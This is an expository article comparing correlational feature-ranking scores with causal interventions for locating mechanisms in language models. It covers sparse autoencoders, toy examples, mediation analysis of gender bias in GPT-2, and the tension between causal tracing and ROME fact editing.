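# Correlational feature ranking and causal mediation as ways of finding mechanisms in language models

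## Features, rankings and interventions in a language model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To study such a model, researchers usually start from a behaviour, such as refusing a request or making a verb agree with its subject, and look for the internal quantities that produce it.

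Researchers have two broad ways to look for the mechanism behind a behaviour. They can record a model's internal quantities over many texts and rank them by how closely they correlate with the behaviour, or they can change a quantity in the middle of a run and measure how the output changes. The two methods often give different results. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that practitioners typically find features by ranking them and then intervene on the ones they find, which assumes that a feature strongly associated with a behaviour will also have a large effect on it.

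### Layers, activations and the residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a part called the MLP, which processes each position separately. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and assigns higher probabilities to tokens with higher scores.

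Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives rather than overwriting that vector. The vector at each position is therefore the sum of the original token vector and every layer's contribution so far. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. They say a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes a linear projection of it, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result back in. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a researcher can find information there that no later layer uses.

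An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors, or a single unit, that researchers treat as a candidate variable in the model's computation. Researchers looking for the mechanism of a behaviour try to find out which of these variables the unedited model relies on and how they affect one another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes the claim that a model relies on a feature from two weaker claims. For sentiment, the weaker claims are that a feature predicts the sentiment of a text and that researchers can use it to push the model towards positive or negative text. The stronger claim is that the model itself uses the feature to represent sentiment. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the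 others.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are poor candidates for features. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the coordinate axes to be meaningful. There may also be far more concepts than coordinates. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles.

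A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to unpick this. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. An encoder computes a value for each dictionary entry $i$ from the activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

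Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero, so an entry is either off or positive. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the entry's decoder direction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

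The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises having many entries on at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Later designs replace ReLU with other functions, usually JumpReLU or TopK, but keep the same structure. Each entry, with its value and its direction, is an SAE feature.

Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. The dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One entry was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another for discussions of brain science. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may remain in an error term that no feature describes.

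For each feature they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. Researchers can check the first claim by reading texts, but they need to experiment on the running model to test the second.

### Scores of association

Suppose a researcher has two sets of texts, one showing the behaviour and one not. An SAE feature has a value at every token, so the researcher first reduces each text to a single number per feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest value in the text. Other researchers average over tokens or keep only the value at the last one. We write the result as $a_i$ and label the two sets + and −.

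The simplest score is the difference of means:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}$$

It favours features that happen to run at large values. Cohen's $d$, the main score in Ma and colleagues' study, corrects for this by dividing by the typical spread within a pile:

$$d_i^{\mathrm{Cohen}} = \frac{\Delta_i}{s_i}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{(n_+ - 1)(s_i^{+})^2 + (n_- - 1)(s_i^{-})^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}$$

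The $n$'s are the numbers of texts in the piles and the $s$'s on the right are the standard deviations within them. As a cross-check Ma and colleagues also computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which depends only on the order of the values. It is the chance that a random text from the first pile has a higher value than a random text from the second, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_i = P(a_i^{+} > a_i^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(a_i^{+} = a_i^{-})$$

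A feature that carries no information scores 0.5, and one that separates the piles perfectly scores 1.

Where each text comes with an outcome $y$, such as whether the model's answer was correct, the Pearson correlation is a natural choice. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, use it on feature values recorded while the model writes its answer:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(a_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

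Pearson correlation picks up only straight-line relationships. Mutual information picks up any kind of dependence:

$$I(a_i; y) = \sum_{a, y} P(a, y) \log \frac{P(a, y)}{P(a)\,P(y)}$$

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, use mutual information to select features in cases where a document in the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. Because mutual information has no sign, they also require a feature's average value to be higher when the model follows the document.

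Last come probe weights. A linear probe is a regression that predicts $y$ from feature values, and its weights are

$$\beta = \mathrm{Cov}(a)^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(a, y)$$

where $a$ now stands for the whole list of features in the regression. With a single feature this reduces to $\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, y) / \mathrm{Var}(a_i)$. With several, each weight depends on which other features are in the fit, and two near-duplicates can trade weight between them almost arbitrarily.

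Several of these scores are closely related. If $y$ is a yes-or-no label and a fraction $p$ of the texts are labeled yes, then $\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, y) = p(1-p)\Delta_i$. The difference of means, the Pearson correlation and the single-feature probe weight are therefore the same covariance, scaled differently. Guo and colleagues use this relationship to extend their analysis of probes to the difference of means and the Pearson correlation. Switching between these scores can reorder the features, because features differ in spread, but it adds no information about the model. AUC and mutual information use more of the distribution, but they are still computed only from recorded values and labels.

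The advantage of all these rankings is that they take little compute. The dictionaries in Zhang and colleagues' experiments hold about 131,000 features per layer, and one pass over the texts scores every feature in every dictionary. Testing each feature by experiment would take at least one extra run per feature per text, unless one settles for a gradient-based estimate of the effect.

### Ablation, patching and steering

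An intervention sets an internal value during a run and lets the rest of the model compute from it. To change SAE feature $i$ from its current value to a new value $f_i'$, a researcher can add just the difference to the activation:

$$x' = x + \big(f_i' - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Lamsiyah and colleagues prefer this form to swapping in the SAE's edited reconstruction because the reconstruction lacks the error term. The measured effect would therefore mix the effect of the edit with the damage from omitting that term. With the formula above, an edit that changes no feature values leaves the activation unchanged.

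**Ablation** replaces the feature's value with zero, with an average, or with a value from an unrelated input. If the output barely changes, either the model was not depending on that value or the rest of the network made up for its loss. The choice of replacement can affect the result. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes zero as the easiest option to implement but one that typically takes the network outside the conditions it was trained in. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeros and random noise can undermine an analysis for this reason. A model's response to a value outside the feature's usual range may reveal little about what the model ordinarily does. Mean ablation inserts one average value, while resample ablation inserts values from many other inputs in turn and averages the resulting effects, so the two can give different answers.

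**Activation patching**, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, overwrites activations in one run of a model with activations saved from an earlier run on a different, chosen input. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in the respect of interest, saves a value from the run on the first, and substitutes it for the model's own value in the run on the second. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes noising, which puts a value from the altered prompt into the original run to see whether the behaviour breaks, from denoising, which puts the original value into the altered run to see whether the behaviour comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for patching, while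 *Causal Abstraction* (2023) would reserve the term "activation patching" for interchange interventions and treat ablation and steering separately.

**Steering** adds a multiple of the feature's direction in order to push the output somewhere:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$. Cho and colleagues set it to the feature's average value on correctly answered examples, which keeps the intervention on the scale of the feature's usual values. Zhang and colleagues, who steer with few features, try multiples of the feature's largest known value.

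### A toy example with three features

A made-up model with three features shows how far the rankings can come apart. Let its output be the score of the opening word of a refusal, and suppose it refuses a request whenever that score is above 4. The score is

$$\text{output} = 2A + 0B + 1C$$

Feature A activates on harmful requests. Feature B activates on words related to weapons, but no later part of the model uses it. Feature C is active at the start of every reply. On requests the model refuses, the average values of A, B and C are 1, 5 and 3, and the output is 5. On requests it answers, the averages are 0, 0 and 3, and the output is 3.

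| Feature | Mean, refused | Mean, answered | Activation difference | Fall in output when the answered value replaces the refused one | Fall in output when zero replaces the refused value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2** | 2 |
| B | 5 | 0 | **5** | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **3** |

Each of the last three columns ranks a different feature first. Feature B ranks first by activation difference, although it has no effect on the output. Feature A ranks first by the effect of swapping values between the conditions, and feature C ranks first by the effect of zero ablation.

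B ranks first because weapons vocabulary and harmful requests tend to occur together. A better statistic, such as AUC, would not necessarily help. Suppose A is 1.25 on 80% of the refused requests and 0 on the rest, which the model refuses for some other reason, while B is 5 on all of them. A's average is still 1, but its AUC is 0.9 and B's is a perfect 1, so B would still rank first.

When A and B always vary together in the recorded data, that data cannot show, even in principle, which one affects the output. A model with the output $0.4B + C$ would give 5 on refused requests and 3 on answered ones, as the original does, but its output would depend on B and not on A. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary inputs show how the output depends on activations only along the directions in which the activations vary across those inputs, so two models can match on every recorded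 value and still respond differently to an intervention. Their smallest example has two identical coordinates, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts that raising it by one will raise the output by one, but the true effect is zero. Texts in which only one of A and B is active can sometimes show which one matters without an intervention. A history question about bombs would work here, because B would be on, A would be off, and the model would answer.

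Guo and colleagues also show the pattern in a real model, Google's open Gemma-2-9B. The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of a sentence about what people in Turkey commonly speak. The researchers ranked SAE features for this kind of task with an importance test that uses only recorded activations. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the activation was only a quarter as large. They picked this case afterwards, under a rule that required a contrast between the methods, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

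Feature C shows how an intervention can mislead. Setting C to zero on a refused request lowers the output from 5 to 2, well below the threshold, and the refusal disappears. Yet C has the same value on both kinds of request, so it cannot explain why the model refuses one and answers the other. Mean ablation avoids this problem because C's average is 3, the value it already has, so the output doesn't change. Zeroing C on both kinds of request and comparing the outputs also avoids it, since the gap between them stays at 2, whereas zeroing A closes it. Steering results also depend on the set-up. Adding 1 to each feature in turn puts A first, with a rise of 2, but adding each feature's value on refused requests puts C first, with a rise of 3.

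Patching gives the right answer in the toy model because it swaps one of the model's actual variables at a time. Real features may not match the variables a model uses, and patching them can then mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example, following an argument by Makelov and co-authors, in which an activation has three coordinates and the output is the sum of the second and third. One input produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and the other produces (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero on both inputs, so the third accounts for the whole difference in output. If the second input's activation is patched with the first's along a direction that mixes the first two coordinates equally, it becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1. The patch appears to have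 found the mechanism, but it has only used the difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which is normally inactive, and has left the third unchanged.

These small models leave out most of what makes a transformer hard to study. For instance, their features do not affect one another, so there is no need to separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. Eight published studies of real models, on subjects ranging from gender bias in GPT-2 to the prediction of wrong answers, used rankings, interventions or both. For each study, we ask whether the behaviour depends on the features it selected, and whether the study's purpose required such features.

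## Gender bias in GPT-2 and the definition of direct and indirect effects

The earliest of the eight studies traced how GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, gets from the name of a profession to a gendered pronoun. Researchers still use the definitions of direct and indirect effect that the study brought to language models, though the models themselves are now only of historical interest. The team wanted an alternative to probes, then a common way to look for important neurons.

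### Ranking neurons with probes

A neuron here is a single coordinate of an activation. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced a simple method that trains a linear probe to predict a property of a word, such as its tense, and ranks neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. Researchers usually judged such a ranking by how well a probe could predict the property from the top neurons alone. Neither the ranking nor this test uses the model's output.

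Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, uses the properties that probes can read from it. They trained a probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on from BERT's activations, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label, then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the percentage correct for four of their six properties.

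| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe | Word prediction, unedited | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find phrase boundaries far more often than chance, yet deleting this information from BERT's last layer did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in these runs. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so calling the information unused is slightly too strong. Across all six properties, they found no correlation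 between a probe's accuracy and the damage from deletion, although six is too few to rule one out.

The deletions were crude, removing 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers for grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of them. They then tried a gentler method that removes one direction per label, computed from the label's average activation. Deleting grammatical relations this way lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 79.5%, while the random control left it at 94.0%. For all three properties, targeted deletion now did more damage than random deletion, though less than before. They had no data to retest phrase boundaries, but deleting too much would exaggerate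 a property's importance, so excessive deletion is unlikely to explain why deleting phrase boundaries had no effect.

A year after *Amnesic Probing*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, put rankings of single neurons to the same kind of test in a multilingual version of BERT. They compared two probe-based rankings with the plain difference of means between labels. One of the probes was linear, and the other modelled each neuron's values as a bell curve. To intervene on a neuron $k$, they moved its value $h_k$ from the average for the current label $z$ towards the average for another label $z'$:

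$$h_k' = h_k + \alpha_k\big(q_k(z') - q_k(z)\big)$$

Here $q_k(z)$ is the neuron's average over words with label $z$, and $\alpha_k$ is larger for neurons nearer the top of the ranking. An edit succeeded if it changed the property but kept the lemma, as when "makes" becomes "made".

The bell-curve ranking was the best of the three for probing with few neurons but the worst for intervention. For Spanish singular and plural in the last layer, editing its top 140 neurons succeeded 16% of the time. Editing the linear probe's top 150 succeeded 23% of the time, and the difference of means reached 40% with 80 neurons. The linear probe did slightly better on English tense, though it needed about twice as many neurons. This comparison favours the difference of means, because the edit moves each neuron by exactly the quantity this method uses to rank it. The rankings differed little when Antverg and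 Belinkov zeroed neurons. In most settings they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in the second layer without changing the output.

### Professions and pronouns

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, started from the model's output instead. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. For a prompt $u$, their measure of bias is the ratio

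$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}$$

A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means that the model gives the stereotypical pronoun a higher probability. For the nurse prompt, GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14.

The researchers then replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones, such as doctor, with "woman", an intervention they call set-gender. For example, "The nurse said that" becomes "The man said that". GPT-2 then assigns a probability of 31.5% to "he" and 2.4% to "she", a ratio of about 13.1. The researchers built 2,873 prompts of this kind from 17 templates and 169 professions.

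### Total, direct and indirect effects

Changing the word alters thousands of internal values at once, and the task is to work out how much of the effect passes through any one of them. Vig and colleagues took their definitions from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's 1992 definition of a direct effect and changed its name from "pure" to "natural".

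In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator because the drug changes how much of it patients take, and that amount changes the outcome. A researcher could find the drug's direct effect by giving patients the drug but holding their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without it. To find the indirect effect, the researcher would withhold the drug but give patients as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

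In GPT-2 the changed word plays the part of the drug, and a neuron or other component $z$ plays the part of the aspirin. Write $y_{\text{null}}(u)$ for the ratio on the original prompt and $y_{\text{set}}(u)$ for the ratio after the change of word. A second subscript gives the run from which the mediator takes its value. The three effects are

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{set}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

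$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{set},\,z_{\text{null}}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set}}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over prompts. The total effect (TE) compares two ordinary runs. For the nurse prompt it is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. The natural direct effect (NDE) changes the word but keeps the mediator at its original value. The natural indirect effect (NIE) keeps the word "nurse" and gives the mediator the value it had in the run with "man", so it is an activation patch. Pearl defines the effects as plain differences. Vig and colleagues divide by the original ratio because it varies so much between prompts.

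The same definitions apply to any component a researcher can overwrite. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) organises a survey of mechanistic interpretability by the kind of mediator each study uses.

### What the measurements found

Vig and colleagues also tested whole attention heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head has its own weights for how much one position draws on the others. They used prompts from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The intervention swaps "she" for "he", and the mediator is a head's attention from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

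| Model | Parameters (millions) | TE, Winobias | TE, Winogender | TE, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distil | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

A model with random weights shows almost no effect, so the effect comes from training. On the two pronoun datasets, the effect mostly grows with model size and then levels off. The professions dataset shows no steady trend, although the largest model has by far the largest effect. The pronoun figures exclude prompts with a negative total effect, as well as the quarter of the remaining prompts with the smallest total effects. On all 160 Winobias prompts, the effect in GPT-2 small is 0.115, less than half the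 figure in the table, but the effect still generally rises with model size.

Changing the attention of just 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The researchers chose the heads one at a time, each time adding the one that increased the effect most, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so ten heads can match the total for all 144.

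One of the three strongest heads attends directly to the person who fits the stereotype. Vig had already identified this head in 2019 by looking at attention patterns, without intervention. But the study has no systematic comparison with a correlational ranking, so it is unclear how many of the ten heads such a ranking would have found.

The neurons' effects were also concentrated. Changing about 4% of neurons at the position of the profession word matched the effect of changing them all, and over half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. But the effects of changing neurons one at a time added up to far less than the effect of changing them all together. In GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to 4.0, while the combined effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another.

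Most of this gap could come from measuring effects with a ratio. If many neurons each added a small, independent amount to the logarithm of the ratio, their separate effects would sum to roughly $\ln(113.3)$, or 4.7, while their joint effect would be 112.3, because their contributions to the ratio itself multiply. This comparison is rough, since the published figures are averages over prompts, but it means that a gap of this size is weak evidence of synergy. For heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. Their total effects are much smaller (0.25 in GPT-2 small), and adding and multiplying small effects give nearly the same result.

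### When direct and indirect effects do not add up

In a linear model the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. They need not do so when the mediator's influence depends on the rest of the input. Consider an output

$$y = x + m + 2xm$$

where the mediator $m$ follows the input, so that $m = x$ in any ordinary run. Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 also changes $m$ from 0 to 1. By intervening, a researcher can produce the two mixed cases as well.

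| Input $x$ | Mediator $m$ | Output $y$ | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ordinary |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | mediator removed |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | mediator installed |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | ordinary |

The total effect is 4. Installing the mediator's new value in the run with the old input raises the output from 0 to 1, so by this test $m$ carries a quarter of the effect. Removing that value from the run with the new input lowers the output from 4 to 1, so by this test $m$ carries three quarters. Both measurements are correct. They differ because the term $2xm$ contributes 2 only when $x$ and $m$ are both 1, so its contribution is included in the second test but not the first. The share carried by $m$ therefore depends on which test is used.

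Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the direct effect is 1, and returning the mediator from its new value to its old one has an effect of −3, so the total effect is $1 - (-3) = 4$. Adding the direct and indirect effects of the same change gives only 2.

The term "natural indirect effect" is confusing because it is used in two ways. For Pearl, and for Vig and colleagues, it means the result of installation, which is 1 in the example. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) follow another convention from the causal inference literature, in which it means the effect of removal, which is 3. They call the installation result the pure indirect effect and show that the two differ by the interaction, which is 2 here.

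Vig and colleagues checked for interaction in their attention experiments and found little, as the direct and indirect effects of heads nearly added up to the total. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* suggests this is because the interaction can only be large if the change of input moves both the mediator and the rest of the model a long way, and swapping one pronoun moves them very little. Even so, the paper's rankings of GPT-2's heads by installation and by removal had a correlation of only 0.603 on a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues. On a task where the two prompts differed more, the correlation in GPT-2 medium fell to 0.15.

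Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two extremes as logic gates. If a behaviour needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, and installing only one does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, installing one restores the behaviour, and removing only one has no effect. Installing a component therefore tests whether it is sufficient in a given context, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Researchers can also apply both tests to SAE features, as in a later case on known and unknown entities.

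Backup components are a real example of the second kind. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence in which John hands something to Mary. One group of heads normally supplies the name "Mary", and a second group takes over when researchers disable the first. When the researchers measured each group's effect by removing it, the main group scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. They also averaged over runs that held various later components at their original values, so that those components could not compensate. By that measure, the main group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

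### What exact measurement leaves open

Medical researchers cannot directly measure a drug's indirect effect on a patient in a trial. Pearl notes that they would have to test the same person twice, because they can only learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take with the drug by giving them the drug, and the patient has then been treated. Researchers have to estimate the effect from different groups of people, assuming that no hidden factor influences both the aspirin and the outcome.

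This problem doesn't arise with a language model, because a researcher can patch the neuron's value from "The man said that" into a run on "The nurse said that". The weights don't change between runs, so the result is exact for that prompt. One reviewer of the conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), objected that the analysis assumes, without saying so, that there are no hidden common causes. That assumption matters when researchers only observe the mediator, but here they set its value themselves, so no hidden cause can have influenced it.

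Researchers using causal mediation still have to choose which words to compare. Because "man" fixes the pronoun by definition and "nurse" only suggests one, a neuron with a large indirect effect can carry the gender of "man" through to the pronoun, but that doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses the same neuron to get from "nurse" to "she". The results also changed when Vig and colleagues replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects in the four smaller models were between 7.5 and 12.5, and in GPT-2 medium the neurons' effects were spread much more evenly across the layers. Vig and colleagues caution that GPT-2 may often have used "they" as a plural.

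The layers identified also depend on the component studied and the method used. Analyzing neurons at the profession word identified the earliest layers, while analyzing attention from the pronoun identified the middle ones. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a later study that used masking to find GPT-2's gender-bias heads, which were mostly in the last four layers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025), masking heads in Llama-7B and measuring the damage gave a different top 20 from ranking heads by how much their output contributes to the final prediction. The heads found by masking were spread throughout the model, unlike those found by the ranking.

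The size of an effect depends on the metric. Measured by the ratio, the total effect on Winobias is about four times as large in GPT-2 xl as in GPT-2 small. Vig and colleagues also computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the two probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. By that measure, the effect rises only from 0.405 to 0.456. The effect was less concentrated in a few components under the other metrics, but the broad pattern was the same. The ratio is still in use, for example in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends this kind of analysis to several components at once.

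## Factual recall: where causal tracing and knowledge editing disagree

Two years after the pronoun study, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal mediation to find the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They then rewrote facts by changing the weights in those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that knowing which layers matter most for recalling a particular fact is almost no help in predicting where an edit to that fact will work.

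### Causal tracing in three runs

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". Causal tracing measures how much restoring a single internal state recovers this answer after the model has stopped giving it.

1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt and save its activations at every layer and token position.
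2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the typical spread of the model's token vectors, and the model will usually get the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again, but at one layer and position they overwrite the activation with the one from the clean run. The later layers compute from there without further interference.

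The state's indirect effect here is the probability of the correct answer in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run, rather than a ratio. Because this measurement starts from the corrupted run, it tests whether restoring the state is sufficient to bring the answer back, not whether the model needs the state.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

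Meng and colleagues then restored a state while holding the later MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that they work through the MLPs above them. Doing the same with attention produced no such pattern. The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

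### Rewriting a fact in one layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP. This matrix turns the MLP's inner activation $k$ into its output $v = Wk$. They treat $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $v$ as the information retrieved with that key.

For a false fact, such as the Space Needle being in Paris, they first average the inner activation at the last subject token over a set of short texts. This gives the key $k_*$. They then search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally they replace $W$ with

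$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the outputs for other keys close to their original values.

To test the method, the team built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative. For neighbouring subjects, the desired answer is the original one, because an edit to the Space Needle's location should not change where the model places other buildings in Seattle.

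| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, in the middle region that tracing had identified. The researchers took this agreement as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

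### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether a layer with a large tracing effect for a particular fact is also a good place to edit it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completes correctly. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J successfully.

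The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers. They measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that restoration recovers, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. For editing they used a rewrite score, where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression across all layers, layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

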